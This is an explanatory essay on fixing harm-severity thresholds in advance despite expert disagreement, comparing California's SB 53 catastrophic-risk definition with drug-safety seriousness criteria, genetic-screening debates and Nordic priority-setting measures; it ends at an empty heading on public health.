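# Setting severity thresholds for harm in advance when experts disagree about what is serious

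## What a severity threshold is and what it decides

A severity threshold is a level of harm set in advance, together with a response that is required once a harm reaches that level or threatens to. Drug regulators have used such thresholds for decades, and AI laws and AI companies' safety policies now contain them too. Setting a threshold in advance means nobody has to argue about where the line is during an emergency, but experts often disagree about which harms are serious, and change their minds.

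For example, California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, defines a "catastrophic risk" as roughly a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (AGORA's archive copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

The legislative record gives little indication of why the figure is 50. It was 100 until July 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on July 16, shows 100 struck out and replaced with 50. The analysis explains at length the amendments on audits, reporting deadlines and penalties, but gives no reason for this one. Elsewhere it describes 100 as a high threshold that captures "only the most dire situations", so perhaps the committee thought it too high.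 New York's legislators had also used 100 in an early version of their own AI safety law, the RAISE Act. They later replaced that version with California's definition of a reportable incident, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

The property figure stayed at $1 billion when the casualty figure fell from 100 to 50. If the two are read as an exchange rate, which the drafters may never have intended, the value of a casualty rose from $10 million to $20 million. A serious injury also counts as much as a death. These points don't make 50 a bad number, but a case for 40 or 75 would have been about as good, and any number has the advantage that a developer can look it up. The choice matters because the same definition determines which risks a large developer's published safety framework must cover, which harms a developer must report,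 which statements about risk can count as unlawfully misleading, and which warnings from employees earn legal protection.

### Severity, seriousness and related terms

Severity is a harm's position on a scale of how bad it is. A burn, for example, can be mild, moderate or severe. Seriousness is a yes-or-no judgment about whether a harm is bad enough to call for a given response. People use the two words almost interchangeably in everyday English, which caused drug regulators enough trouble that they wrote a note on the difference. The FDA's *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995), the US edition of an international guideline on adverse reactions in drug trials, uses "severe" to describe the intensity of an event. A severe event may still matter little medically, and the guideline gives the example of a severe headache. A heart attack can be mild, and the patient may hardly feel it, but it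 is serious because it threatens life and usually means a hospital stay. Under the guideline, a company's duty to report depends on seriousness rather than severity, and seriousness is judged by outcomes and by what doctors had to do.

Whether a harm is serious also depends on the response being considered, so the question can't be answered until someone names that response. In *Beyond severity*, which discusses genetic screening for prospective parents, Dive, Laberge and colleagues (2024) point out that policymakers might treat a condition as severe when deciding who should have access to treatment, and as not severe when deciding which conditions to screen for. (They use "severe" here for the yes-or-no judgment, and say that neither "severe" nor "serious" has an agreed definition for diseases in general.)

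A harm's likelihood varies independently of its severity. SB 53 sets a numerical threshold for severity but not for likelihood, where it requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material".

A threshold refers to a harm, but the people applying it often cannot see the harm directly or in time. They rely on a trigger, an observable fact that sets off the response and may stand in for the harm. Hospital admission is a trigger in drug safety, and a model's score on a test of its abilities can be one in AI. Triggers are imperfect substitutes. For example, hospitals sometimes admit people who turn out to have little wrong with them.

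The remaining terms describe how close a situation has come to causing harm. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a loose railing on a balcony. If the railing gives way and someone falls, that is an incident. If the person catches hold of the door frame instead, that is a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Usage in AI is less settled. Sidhu and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, includes near misses among its incidents, while the definition used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, covers only events that have actually caused harm. They also ask when one incident ends and another begins, which matters when a threshold is based on the number of people harmed. If the same fault in the same model injures ten people in each of six hospitals, that could count as one incident with 60 casualties,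 which is above California's threshold, or as six separate incidents, each far below it.

### Three uses of a threshold

One use of a severity threshold is to decide whether to intervene in a particular case. The person applying it, often a doctor, decides while the harm is under way or looks imminent, knows a good deal about the individual, and can usually find out more. In a blinded drug trial, for example, neither the company nor the doctors know which patients are taking the drug. When a patient has a serious reaction that calls for urgent reporting, the FDA guideline recommends that the company find out what that patient alone was taking and, where possible, keep this from the statisticians. Dive and colleagues see some benefit in leaving the definition of severity vague in the clinic, because a family can then judge a condition by what it could cope with. Someone designing a screening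 programme for a population has to decide earlier, for everyone, and without such details about each person.

For reporting, by contrast, the company that made the product normally applies the threshold, after the event and under a deadline. Drug companies following the FDA guideline have 7 calendar days to notify regulators of an unexpected reaction that was fatal or life-threatening, and 15 days for other serious, unexpected reactions. Under SB 53, an AI developer must report a reportable incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Both regimes allow reports based on incomplete information. A drug company must file its first report once it has an identifiable patient, a suspect drug, a source, and a serious and unexpected event that the drug may reasonably have caused. An AI developer can amend its report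 later. California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, but a report does not by itself commit anyone to further action.

The third use is release gating, which makes the release or internal use of an AI model depend on passing a stated test of risk. The developer applies the threshold before anyone has come to harm, using test results and forecasts as evidence. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and to describe how they review the results when deciding whether to release the model or use it extensively in-house. The law lets companies choose their thresholds and does not itself forbid the release of a model that crosses one, though a large developer must comply with its own published framework. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have banned the release of models posing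 an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

Companies mostly express these gates as capability thresholds, levels of model ability that they treat as a sign that severe harm has become possible. The committee's July analysis quotes OpenAI's April 2025 statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would cross the company's "high risk" threshold. OpenAI based this statement on a set of biology evaluations, and nobody had been hurt.

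So applying the threshold of 50 casualties involves quite different work depending on its use. To report an incident, a developer's staff count casualties, but to decide whether to release a model, they have to estimate whether it might contribute to more than 50 casualties through the actions of strangers, before anyone outside the company has used it. The threshold looks equally precise in both cases, although the count may be off by a few and the estimate could easily be off by a factor of a hundred.

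### Two errors

Someone applying a threshold can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is acting on a harm that was not serious, and a miss is failing to act on one that was. Perfect measurement would make it possible to avoid both, but in practice assessors rely on uncertain signs, and some trivial cases look worse than some serious ones. A lower threshold therefore catches more of the serious cases but also more of the trivial ones, and a higher threshold catches fewer of both.

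The threshold for acting should depend on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. If *p* is the probability that a case is serious, *F* the loss from a false alarm and *M* the loss from a miss, then acting has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*F* and holding back has an expected loss of *pM*. Acting is therefore better whenever *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If the two errors are equally bad, one should act when the case is more likely serious than not. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, one should act whenever *p* is above 5 percent. Two experts can thus agree on every fact of a case, including *p*, and still disagree about whether to act, because they weigh the errors differently.

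A false alarm in reporting wastes some staff time, whereas a false alarm in a release decision keeps a useful product off the market. That is a reason to set a lower threshold for reporting than for release. SB 53 partly does this. If a developer loses control of a model and one person is injured, the developer must report it, even though one injury is far below the 50-person threshold.

Legislators moved the threshold in both directions while drafting SB 53. They halved the casualty figure, which made the law less likely to miss serious harm. By September, according to the committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), they had also responded to the bill's opponents by requiring reports of several kinds of incident only when actual harm occurred. Under the July draft, developers had to report any theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. The final text requires a report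 only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. Developers therefore don't have to report thefts that cause no such harm, but the state may not learn of a theft whose consequences have yet to appear.

The same trade-off underlies the "evidence dilemma" that both analyses quote from the International AI Safety Report. Governments that act on limited evidence may take unnecessary precautions, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared.

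Only better information reduces both errors at once, and it is scarce. Sidhu and colleagues describe how more sensitive automated monitors produce more alerts for staff to check. They also cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. Companies can therefore have too many alerts and too many missed incidents at the same time.

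### Rules and standards

Legal scholars approach the general question of when to fix a line by distinguishing rules from standards. A speed limit of 65 miles per hour is a rule because the legislature decides its content before anyone drives. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards, case by case, what it means.

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) compares the two by cost. Rules tend to be more expensive to create, because someone has to do the research and make the decision at the outset. Standards tend to be more expensive to use, because each person who wants to comply, and whoever later judges their conduct, has to work out what the standard requires. The case for a rule is therefore stronger the more often it will be applied. A rule that costs $1 million more to write than a standard, but saves $10,000 each time someone applies it,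 pays for itself after 100 applications. Where occasions are few or very different from one another, a standard is likely to be cheaper. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow the law when they can find out cheaply what a rule means for something they are planning.

Numerical thresholds can still make sense for catastrophes, which are rare, because the relevant frequency is how often people need to consult the law, not how often catastrophes happen. An AI developer needs to know where the threshold is each time it tests or releases a model, whether or not anything goes wrong.

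*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes when a law's content is set from how detailed it is. SB 53's threshold of 50 people is simple and was set in advance. Simple rules cover some cases they should exclude and miss others they should cover. An incident with 50 casualties falls outside SB 53's definition, while one with 51 may fall inside it. Legislators could have set a more detailed rule in advance, such as one that gave deaths more weight than injuries.

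SB 53 combines a rule, the figure of 50, with standards: "foreseeable", "material", and "serious injury", which the law's list of definitions leaves out. If an incident comes near the threshold, the dispute may well be over whether a broken arm is a serious injury or whether the model contributed materially to it, and the figure of 50 does not settle either question.

### Two difficulties with fixing the line early

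Anyone who sets a severity threshold in advance makes two assumptions, both open to doubt: that people can say where serious harm begins, and that it will still begin there when the time comes to act.

Dive and colleagues report that experts agree about which genetic conditions are very severe and which are very mild, but there is a substantial grey area between them. They expect the dispute over that area to be intractable, since people's judgments depend on their experience of a condition and on how they assess quality of life. In AI, disagreement about seriousness is easy to confuse with disagreement about likelihood. The committee's September analysis notes "considerable disagreement among experts" over the risk from rogue or deceptive AI, and attributes it partly to a small, though growing, body of evidence. Those experts presumably agree that 51 deaths would be terrible. They disagree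 about whether the deaths are at all likely, and more evidence could in principle resolve that. More evidence would help less if two doctors knew the same facts about a condition but disagreed about how bad it is to live with.

The seriousness of a harm can also change. How serious a hereditary condition is depends partly on the treatments available, so a new drug can move a condition across a threshold even if the threshold stays the same. The expert group that Newsom convened after the veto advised policymakers to make sure they could update the numbers in AI thresholds and replace the measures themselves. SB 53 includes a yearly review, with the first recommendations due by January 1, 2027, and the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page has a form for public input. The review covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large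 frontier developer", which determine who must comply. It does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so the figure of 50 stands until the Legislature changes it.

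## Why experts disagree about seriousness: the case of genetic conditions

Genetics is a good field for checking whether people can say where serious harm begins, because many of its rules depend on the answer. Boardman (2025), in *Severity in a genomic age*, describes severity as a gatekeeper for several technologies. Prenatal testing looks for conditions in a fetus, and a result can lead to a decision about abortion. Embryo testing examines IVF embryos before one is transferred to the womb. Carrier screening tests prospective parents, who are usually healthy, for gene variants that could cause a disease in their children. The people who decide which conditions justify offering each test usually choose the serious ones.

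Older genetic tests were expensive, so laboratories screened only for the most severe and common diseases. As Lazarin, Hawthorne and colleagues (2014) explain in *Systematic Classification of Disease Severity for Evaluation of Expanded Carrier Screening Panels*, newer methods can cover hundreds or thousands of mutations for little extra money. Panel designers now need a reason other than cost to leave a condition out.

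Countries apply the severity criterion to different decisions. German law makes severity a condition for embryo testing but, Boardman notes, omits it from the rules on prenatal testing and abortion, under which doctors consider how continuing the pregnancy would affect the woman's health. Japan is stricter about embryo testing, which its society of obstetricians and gynaecologists has approved for only 17 conditions, according to Takahashi, Iizuka and Sawai (2025), in *Reevaluating 'seriousness' in genetic conditions*. American ethics guidance on diseases that begin in adulthood is looser. It accepts embryo testing for serious conditions that lack adequate treatment and, according to a 2025 case report, *Pediatric predictive testing to inform preimplantation genetic testing*, for other conditions "as a matter of reproductive liberty". An American couple may therefore not need to show that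 such a condition is serious.

### What geneticists call serious

People in the field still cite a 2002 survey by Wertz and Knoppers as evidence that "serious" has no agreed meaning. According to Taylor-Sands, Johnston and Mills (2024), in *Should the scope of NIPT be limited by a 'threshold of seriousness'?*, 1,264 genetics professionals gave examples of conditions they considered lethal, serious but not lethal, and not serious. They listed 267 conditions as serious, of which 46 percent also appeared on the "not serious" list and 41 percent on the "lethal" list.

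Geneticists may be less divided than these figures suggest. A condition appears on two lists if just one person puts it on each, so the more people mention it, the more likely this is to happen. Suppose 200 respondents name a condition and each has a 1 percent chance of calling it not serious. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. If only ten people name it, the chance is about 10 percent. A well-known condition could easily appear on both lists even if 99 percent of geneticists agree about it.

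One condition can also include very different illnesses. Spinal muscular atrophy, which weakens the muscles, has one form that usually kills in infancy and another that begins in adulthood and doesn't shorten life. If two geneticists have different forms in mind, one could classify the condition as "lethal" and the other as "not serious" without disagreeing about any patient.

The survey shows that there is no list of serious conditions that everyone in the field accepts, so a legislator can't just copy one. Because respondents chose their own examples, the survey doesn't show how opinion divides on any particular condition. Finding that out requires many people to rate the same conditions.

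### A severity scale built from symptoms

Lazarin and colleagues did this on a small scale. They worked at Counsyl, a company that sold carrier screening, and wanted a way to classify new diseases without running a survey for each one. In April 2013 they invited 3,184 doctors, geneticists and genetic counsellors to take part, and 192 (about 6 percent) did. Seven in ten of the participants were genetic counsellors.

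Each respondent rated how much 15 features of disease matter to severity, on a scale from 1 to 10, and then rated five diseases from a pool of 15 as mild, moderate, severe or profound. The researchers told respondents to consider the untreated course of each disease and gave them a table showing which features it had. They then averaged each feature's scores and grouped features with similar averages, which gave four tiers.

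| Tier | Features | Average importance (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Life shortened to infancy, or to childhood or adolescence; intellectual disability | 9.1 to 9.5 |
| 2 | Life shortened to early adulthood; impaired mobility; malformed internal organs | 7.7 to 8.0 |
| 3 | Impaired sight, hearing, touch or other senses; immune deficiency or cancer; mental illness; unusual physical appearance | 6.4 to 7.0 |
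| 4 | Reduced fertility | 4.0 |

The classification counts only features that at least 25 percent of untreated patients have. A disease is profound if it has more than one Tier 1 feature. It is severe if it has exactly one, or if it has a Tier 2 feature and at least three others from Tiers 2 and 3. Any other disease with a Tier 2 or Tier 3 feature is moderate, and the rest are mild. Untreated cystic fibrosis, for example, is severe because it has one Tier 1 feature, a life shortened to childhood or adolescence. Canavan disease, a brain disorder, is profound because it also causes intellectual disability, another Tier 1 feature. A common form of inherited deafness, caused by variants in the gene GJB2, has a single Tier 3 feature and is moderate.

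The rule reproduces how respondents had grouped the 15 diseases, which is a weak test because respondents had the list of features in front of them when they rated each disease, and the researchers wrote the rule after seeing the ratings. They asked for a replication before anyone used the rule in the clinic. They also found a problem with how it classifies the worst form of alpha-thalassaemia, a blood disorder. This form always kills the fetus or newborn, yet it doesn't meet the criteria for profound, because the child dies before anyone could observe an intellectual disability. The researchers recognised the problem because they already had a sense of how bad the disease is, which the rule had failed to capture.

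The 25 percent cut-off is also open to question. It was the most popular answer, with 75 votes, but 100 of the 192 respondents wanted a higher figure.

On a scale from 1 (mild) to 4 (profound), individual ratings of GJB2 deafness ranged from 1 to 4, with an average of 1.85. All 15 diseases got at least one rating of profound, though as in the 2002 survey, such extremes may come from one or two people. The averages look more sensible, with Canavan disease at 3.66 and cystic fibrosis at 2.98, both well above deafness. So a group can produce a plausible ranking even though its members would put the same disease in different categories. To set a threshold, someone must also decide how far down the ranking to go.

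### What people with the conditions report

Lazarin and colleagues surveyed professionals and suggested that a further study ask patients. *What is a 'serious' genetic condition?* (Boardman and Clark, 2021) analysed 469 surveys and 45 interviews from adults with conditions including cystic fibrosis, haemophilia, thalassaemia, fragile X syndrome and spinal muscular atrophy. The taxonomy had been applied to all of these named conditions except haemophilia, and each one it was applied to counted as severe.

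About 83 percent of the survey respondents agreed that a good quality of life is possible with their condition. The paper states that the "vast majority" also reported good health, but across all the groups only 55 percent described their current health and wellbeing as good or very good, and 12 percent described it as bad or very bad. It's also easier to agree that a good life is possible with a condition than to say that one's own life is good. Many respondents saw no contradiction between suffering and living well. Of the 21 people with cystic fibrosis, 19 said it causes suffering and 17 said a good quality of life is possible.

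The most surprising result is that people with type 2 spinal muscular atrophy reported good health more often than people with type 4, clinically the mildest form. Type 2 begins in infancy, and people with it can typically sit but not walk. Type 4 begins in adulthood. Ten of 13 people with type 2 reported good health, compared with 4 of 18 with type 4, a statistically significant difference despite the small groups. The interviews suggest this is because people with type 4, unlike those with type 2, had a former life to compare with their present one. Mark, a 25-year-old with type 2 who used a wheelchair full-time and a machine to support his breathing, considered himself both healthy and disabled. Helen, who learned at 37 that she had type 4, had lost her job and much of her independence.

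Social circumstances also seem to matter. Among the 27 people who thought a good quality of life was impossible with their condition, 78 percent felt unsupported by society, compared with 36 percent of those who thought it was possible. Lack of support may make life worse, or people whose lives are going badly may find support inadequate that others would find sufficient.

This doesn't prove the professionals wrong. Healthier people may have been more willing to take part, and the survey couldn't include infants who die of the worst form of spinal muscular atrophy. The respondents' reports also reflect any treatment they receive, whereas the taxonomy rates diseases as if untreated. With lifelong transfusions and drugs, for instance, a person with thalassaemia can live almost as long as anyone else. But the study shows that a clinical ranking can be the reverse of one based on patients' reports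 of their own health, even within a single disease.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Some disagreements about seriousness are about facts. Familial dysautonomia, an inherited nerve disorder, carries some risk of intellectual disability. Lazarin and colleagues put that risk below their 25 percent cut-off and classified the disease as severe. If a better study found a risk of 30 percent, the same rule would classify it as profound. Two experts who accept the rule but trust different estimates will classify the disease differently, and more data can settle their disagreement.

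Experts who agree on all the facts may still differ over how to summarise them when patients vary. Fragile X syndrome affects some people far more than others, and males more than females. One doctor might rate it by the typical patient and another by the worst-affected. To resolve this, they need a convention for turning a range of outcomes into one rating, such as the 25 percent cut-off, rather than another study of fragile X. Prospective parents may adopt a different convention. Boardman describes research on couples with a high chance of having a child with a genetic condition. When the condition was highly variable, they focused on the worst case, because the milder possibilities made it harder to decide.

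Disagreement about GJB2 deafness depends more on values. *Cascade counselling and testing. Recommendations of the European Society of Human Genetics* (2025) notes that hearing impairment neither threatens nor shortens life, and asks whether that makes it less serious. The medical model of disability treats deafness as mainly a biological problem, while the social model attributes much of the handicap to stigma and to barriers that other people have put up. Two people could know the same deaf child equally well, accept the same forecast of the child's life and still disagree about how bad deafness is, so better evidence about outcomes would do little to resolve their disagreement.

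Another question is whose assessment should count. For spinal muscular atrophy, a clinician who goes by age of onset and muscle weakness will rank type 2 as worse than type 4, but patients' reports of their health suggest the opposite ranking. Patients can also disagree with one another. In *The attitudes of individuals with or at risk of adult-onset genetic conditions*, a 2025 systematic review, some people with a high inherited risk of breast and ovarian cancer didn't think it severe enough to consider embryo testing, and one said she wouldn't go through IVF "just for the BRCA gene". But another participant, frustrated that France didn't allow embryo testing for it, asked, "Do they think we don't die enough?" Parents may also experience a child's condition quite differently from the child, as Dive and colleagues observe.

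Experts may also disagree because they mean different things by "serious". Japan's obstetric society at first refused embryo testing for retinoblastoma, a childhood eye cancer, because it was "treatable". The applicant had lived with the cancer herself and was raising a child who had it. She appealed, and the society approved the testing after six years. The reviewers apparently took "serious" to mean roughly "bad and without adequate treatment", whereas the applicant was presumably thinking of how the cancer and its treatment affect a person's life. They could have agreed on every medical fact and still reached opposite verdicts. A written rule can prevent this confusion by stating whether treatability counts, although people may then argue about whether it should.

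### The argument against any threshold

Taylor-Sands and colleagues conclude that prenatal screening should have no threshold of seriousness. They are writing about non-invasive prenatal testing (NIPT), which analyses fragments of DNA from the pregnancy in the woman's blood. Doctors first used it to screen for Down syndrome and other conditions caused by an extra chromosome, and companies now sell versions that screen for many more conditions. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, recommended against using NIPT for "less significant" conditions, but gave little guidance on which conditions those are beyond a few examples, such as a syndrome associated with cleft lip and palate.

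The argument starts from the premise that seriousness varies from person to person, so any definition in a guideline would be arbitrary. The evidence offered is the 2002 survey, the study by Boardman and Clark, and the authors' own research, in which Australian health professionals judged seriousness by anything from life expectancy to the effect on other people. The premise is convincing for the grey area but much less so for conditions that always kill newborns. Even an arbitrary definition can be useful, just as drivers benefit from knowing the speed limit although its exact value is arbitrary.

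The next premise is that drawing a line stigmatises people whose conditions fall on the serious side. The paper quotes a Down Syndrome Australia report on what people infer from the existence of a test: "people must think it must be pretty bad". But because that inference comes from the test being available, a test with no threshold would cover more conditions and invite the same inference about more people. The paper's reply is that the problem is worse when outsiders impose the line without hearing from those who live with the conditions.

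They then ask who would draw the line. If doctors do it, they override the pregnant woman's own judgment, and if the state does, it comes uncomfortably close to eugenics. But somebody makes this choice under any system. In Germany, leaving severity out of the law on prenatal testing has given doctors more power, and Boardman reports that this too can reduce women's autonomy. Dive and colleagues say that where no guidelines exist, commercial providers of carrier screening often choose conditions that will make their product more competitive.

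The premise about autonomy is the most important. Prospective parents may want information to prepare for a child's needs or for reassurance, and a threshold would deny it to them. Taylor-Sands and colleagues cite a 2019 study which found that pregnant women's interest in screening for a condition doesn't always match how serious they think it is. If a woman wants to know and is paying for the test herself, a committee's view that the condition is mild seems a poor reason to stop her. But money that a public programme spends on one test isn't available for something else. Taylor-Sands and colleagues largely set that problem aside. They accept that cost and test performance may limit what a test covers, and object only to seriousness as a limit.

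The last premise is that information, counselling and consent address the worries behind the threshold, such as discrimination and testing becoming routine, better than the threshold does. The authors' own survey of Australian providers shows that current practice falls short. Just over half of respondents considered counselling before the test moderately adequate, and a fifth considered it inadequate. Only 44 percent used neutral language, such as "high chance", when describing a positive result. The authors recommend more training, more time and better materials, all of which cost money.

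This is a good argument against withholding information from people who ask for it, but a weaker one against using seriousness to decide what a health service should offer everyone. A middle way is to let each couple decide how severe the conditions in their screening should be. *Reproductive carrier screening*, a German overview from 2026, cites an Australian study in which prospective parents wanted this choice. A scale like that of Lazarin and colleagues could support it by sorting conditions into tiers.

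### Two ways to keep a limit

Other ethicists have tried to keep the idea of a limit while accepting that "serious" has no precise definition. In *Unpacking the notion of "serious" genetic conditions*, Kleiderman, Boardman and colleagues (2024) propose a list of considerations, based on a literature review and an international workshop. It has four core dimensions: medical criteria, access to treatment, access to support and resources, and the experience of individuals and families. They illustrate the third with a spinal cord injury, which is very different to live with in a country that has good roads and assistive technology than in one that doesn't.

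The assessment has four procedural elements. Decision-makers should be fair and open about their aims and evidence, consider the effects on the particular patient and family, share decisions with them, and check that health workers have the training to do this well.

The authors say this is a guide to what people should discuss, not a definition of seriousness, and that the weight of each dimension depends on the setting. When dimensions conflict, a doctor advising a couple should give more weight to personal circumstances, and a government planning a programme should give more to measurable medical facts. They expect fewer conditions to count as serious for population programmes than for individual care. This answers part of Taylor-Sands and colleagues' case, because couples can still judge for themselves while a public programme can be selective.

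But the framework doesn't set a threshold for programmes. Two committees could apply all eight considerations carefully and still produce different lists. A follow-up paper, *Operationalizing a Framework for Appraising Seriousness to Guide Decision-Making in Prenatal Care* (Kleiderman, Laberge and colleagues, 2026), applies the framework to three hypothetical couples, who receive results indicating Down syndrome, spinal muscular atrophy and a gene variant of uncertain significance. Kleiderman and colleagues acknowledge that expectant parents may agree on what to consider and still weigh it differently. Such a couple at least knows what they disagree about, which is useful in a consultation but not enough for someone who has to write a list of conditions.

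Hearing from patients can also change people's views in ways that are hard to interpret. Takahashi and colleagues surveyed 78 participants at a workshop in Hiroshima before and after people with hereditary cancer spoke about their lives. The share with favourable attitudes to marriage, pregnancy and family planning with embryo testing rose from 54 to 71 percent. Participants also became less likely to see embryo testing mainly as a way to reduce the burden on society. The study had no comparison group, and different speakers might have changed the audience's views differently. A committee that wants to learn from patients' experience therefore has to consider whom it invites.

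Dive and colleagues go further and propose replacing severity with utility as the criterion for carrier screening. They use "utility" to mean how useful a result is for a couple's decisions about having children. They argue that utility, unlike severity, takes account of the purpose of screening and of what a couple can do with a result, such as embryo testing or prenatal diagnosis. They also argue that because utility is a property of information, a government can assess it without passing judgment on the lives of people who have the condition.

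Some of Boardman and Clark's results fit this proposal well. Of the people with cystic fibrosis, 81 percent supported prenatal screening for the condition, but only 14 percent found it acceptable to end a pregnancy because of it. They evidently thought parents could use the information, even though they did not think lives like their own should be prevented.

But Dive and colleagues admit that utility still depends on severity. They say that a result is more useful the more severe the condition is, and that screening should cover conditions "sufficiently severe" for many prospective parents to find it acceptable to take steps to avoid them. Mackenzie's Mission, an Australian pilot that offered screening for more than 750 conditions to about 10,000 couples, used a similar test. One of its criteria was whether a typical couple would probably try not to have a child with the condition. Researchers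 can measure part of this by asking couples what they would do, but somebody still has to decide how many couples are enough. Because Dive and colleagues count only information that could affect reproductive decisions, their criterion would also exclude results that people want out of curiosity.

### Agreement without a shared definition

Barra, Broqvist and colleagues (2019), in *Severity as a Priority Setting Criterion*, suggest a reason why none of these proposals has ended the argument. Severity may be an essentially contested concept, a term the philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced in the 1950s for concepts such as art and democracy. People agree that these concepts matter and have many aspects, but they keep disagreeing, with good reasons on each side, about which aspects are most important. Taylor-Sands and colleagues cite Barra and colleagues as having shown that severity is such a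 concept, but Barra and colleagues say only that it may be prudent to analyse it as one.

Their reasons are fairly persuasive. Severity draws on need, urgency, fairness, the risk of death and human dignity, and there is no agreed formula for combining them. It may also depend on what a person wants, since infertility is hardly severe for someone who doesn't want children. Calling a condition severe is also often a way to claim priority for it, so people have a stake in which conditions are called severe. Kleiderman and colleagues describe how, in genetics, some people want society to recognise a condition as serious so that it will pay for treatment and support, while others living with a condition want society to see it as less serious and more acceptable.

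Still, persistent disagreement doesn't prove that a concept is essentially contested in Gallie's sense. Better data or a clearer rule would resolve some of the disagreement about how serious familial dysautonomia or retinoblastoma is. Gallie's idea fits best where people differ over values or over whose assessment counts, and another survey of experts is unlikely to produce a consensus on those questions.

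Norway and Sweden both give priority to patients with severe conditions, even when treating them is less cost-effective. This has broad public support, but the two countries measure severity differently. Norwegian commissions have relied on the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life adjusted for how good the person's health is. In 2014 one commission proposed measuring severity by how far a patient's lifetime total falls short of 80 QALYs. In 2015 another preferred "absolute shortfall", which counts only the future QALYs a patient stands to lose compared with a healthy person of the same age.

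The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In an invented example that uses the real formulas, a 70-year-old has had 68 QALYs and can expect 4 more with a disease or 14 without it, while a 20-year-old has had 20 and can expect 50 more with a different disease or 58 without it. On the lifetime measure, the younger patient's condition is more severe, with a loss of 80 − (20 + 50) = 10 QALYs against 80 − (68 + 4) = 8 for the older patient. On absolute shortfall, the older patient's condition is more severe, with a loss of 14 − 4 = 10 against 58 − 50 = 8 for the younger patient. Sweden has generally avoided both measures because it forbids taking a patient's age into account, but it still sets numerical limits. In recent decisions, its pharmaceutical benefits agency has accepted a cost of about 1,000,000 kronor per QALY for the most severe conditions and 500,000 for moderate ones.

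Barra and colleagues borrow a second idea, the incompletely theorised agreement, to explain how people can act together despite such differences. In such an agreement, people agree at some levels and leave others unsettled. They may share a principle but not a way of measuring it, as Norway and Sweden do, or agree about what to do in a particular case but not how to describe it. If a rabid dog bites someone lightly, one doctor may call the wound minor and another severe, because rabies is almost always fatal without prompt treatment. Both will treat the patient immediately.

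*Outcomes of an International Workshop on Preconception Expanded Carrier Screening* (Molster, Lister and colleagues, 2017) reports on a 2015 meeting of 41 experts. They generally agreed that carrier screening should cover only severe or serious conditions, but worried that neither word had an agreed definition. Some proposed limiting "severe" to conditions that kill in the newborn period or early childhood, which they thought would cause less ethical controversy. It probably would, but it would also exclude cystic fibrosis. Life expectancy with cystic fibrosis is about 47 years in the UK, and American medical bodies already recommend offering everyone carrier screening for it.

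## How medicine, public health and finance combine fixed criteria with judgment

Regulators often have to act on serious harm without an agreed definition of it. Many write down the clear cases in advance and leave the rest to judgment. Drug safety, public health, finance and embryo testing each do this differently.

### Drug safety: listed outcomes and a clause for the rest

Drug regulators and companies agree on standards through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), whose definition of a serious adverse event has changed little since the 1990s. For drugs already on sale, the current version is in the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), which took effect in the EU in March 2026. An event is serious if it results in death, threatens life, requires or prolongs a hospital stay, causes persistent or significant disability, or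 is a birth defect.

When a company learns of a suspected reaction, its staff check it against this list. They also check whether the reaction is unexpected, meaning that the product's label omits it or describes something different in nature or severity. If they are unsure, they must treat it as unexpected. The company has 15 days to report a reaction that is both serious and unexpected, the same deadline as for most such reactions in drug trials. If later information turns a non-serious case into a serious one, a new 15-day period begins on the day the company receives that information.

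Most of these outcomes are easy to observe. The guideline also limits "life-threatening" to cases where the patient was at risk of death at the time, which excludes reactions that might have killed the patient if they had been worse. Someone still has to judge when a disability is "significant".

The definition leaves much more to judgment in its last category, the "important medical event". An event that meets none of the other criteria can still count as serious if, on medical and scientific judgment, it might endanger the patient or require treatment to prevent one of the listed outcomes. One example is an allergic narrowing of the airways that a doctor treats intensively at home. Because the treatment works, the patient survives and never goes to hospital, so the case would not count as serious under a list of outcomes alone.

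Companies are likely to classify the same event differently under a clause this open, so the European Medicines Agency keeps a list of medical terms that normally describe important events. The agency's *EudraVigilance Important Medical Event Terms (IME) List Explanatory Note* (2009) describes how the list was first made. It began with a list that the British drug regulator already used. Thirteen volunteers with medical backgrounds, six of them from the drug industry's European federation, then divided most of the dictionary of adverse events among themselves, with four or six people usually assessing each group of terms. They marked each term as always serious, serious in some circumstances, or not serious in itself. The majority decided, and in a tie the more cautious rating won. If three assessors thought a term was always serious and three thought it depended on the circumstances, it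 was recorded as always serious.

The list's makers counted all infections, tumours and congenital disorders as serious without having the volunteers vote on them, though they acknowledged that not everyone would agree about a few of the terms. The agency later became more selective. The European Medicines Agency's *Inclusion/exclusion criteria for the “Important Medical Events” list* (2020) leaves out birthmarks and most cysts and polyps. It also leaves out haemophilia, thalassaemia and Huntington's disease, even though they are serious, because drugs don't cause inherited disorders. A list made for drug safety would therefore be a poor guide to which conditions carrier screening should cover.

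The list is guidance, and companies still have to judge each case. For example, the list includes neither anaemia nor blood transfusion, but the 2020 criteria advise companies to treat anaemia as serious if the patient needs a transfusion. "Anaemia" can mean anything from slight tiredness to an emergency, so no list of terms could classify every case correctly.

### Public health: named diseases and four questions

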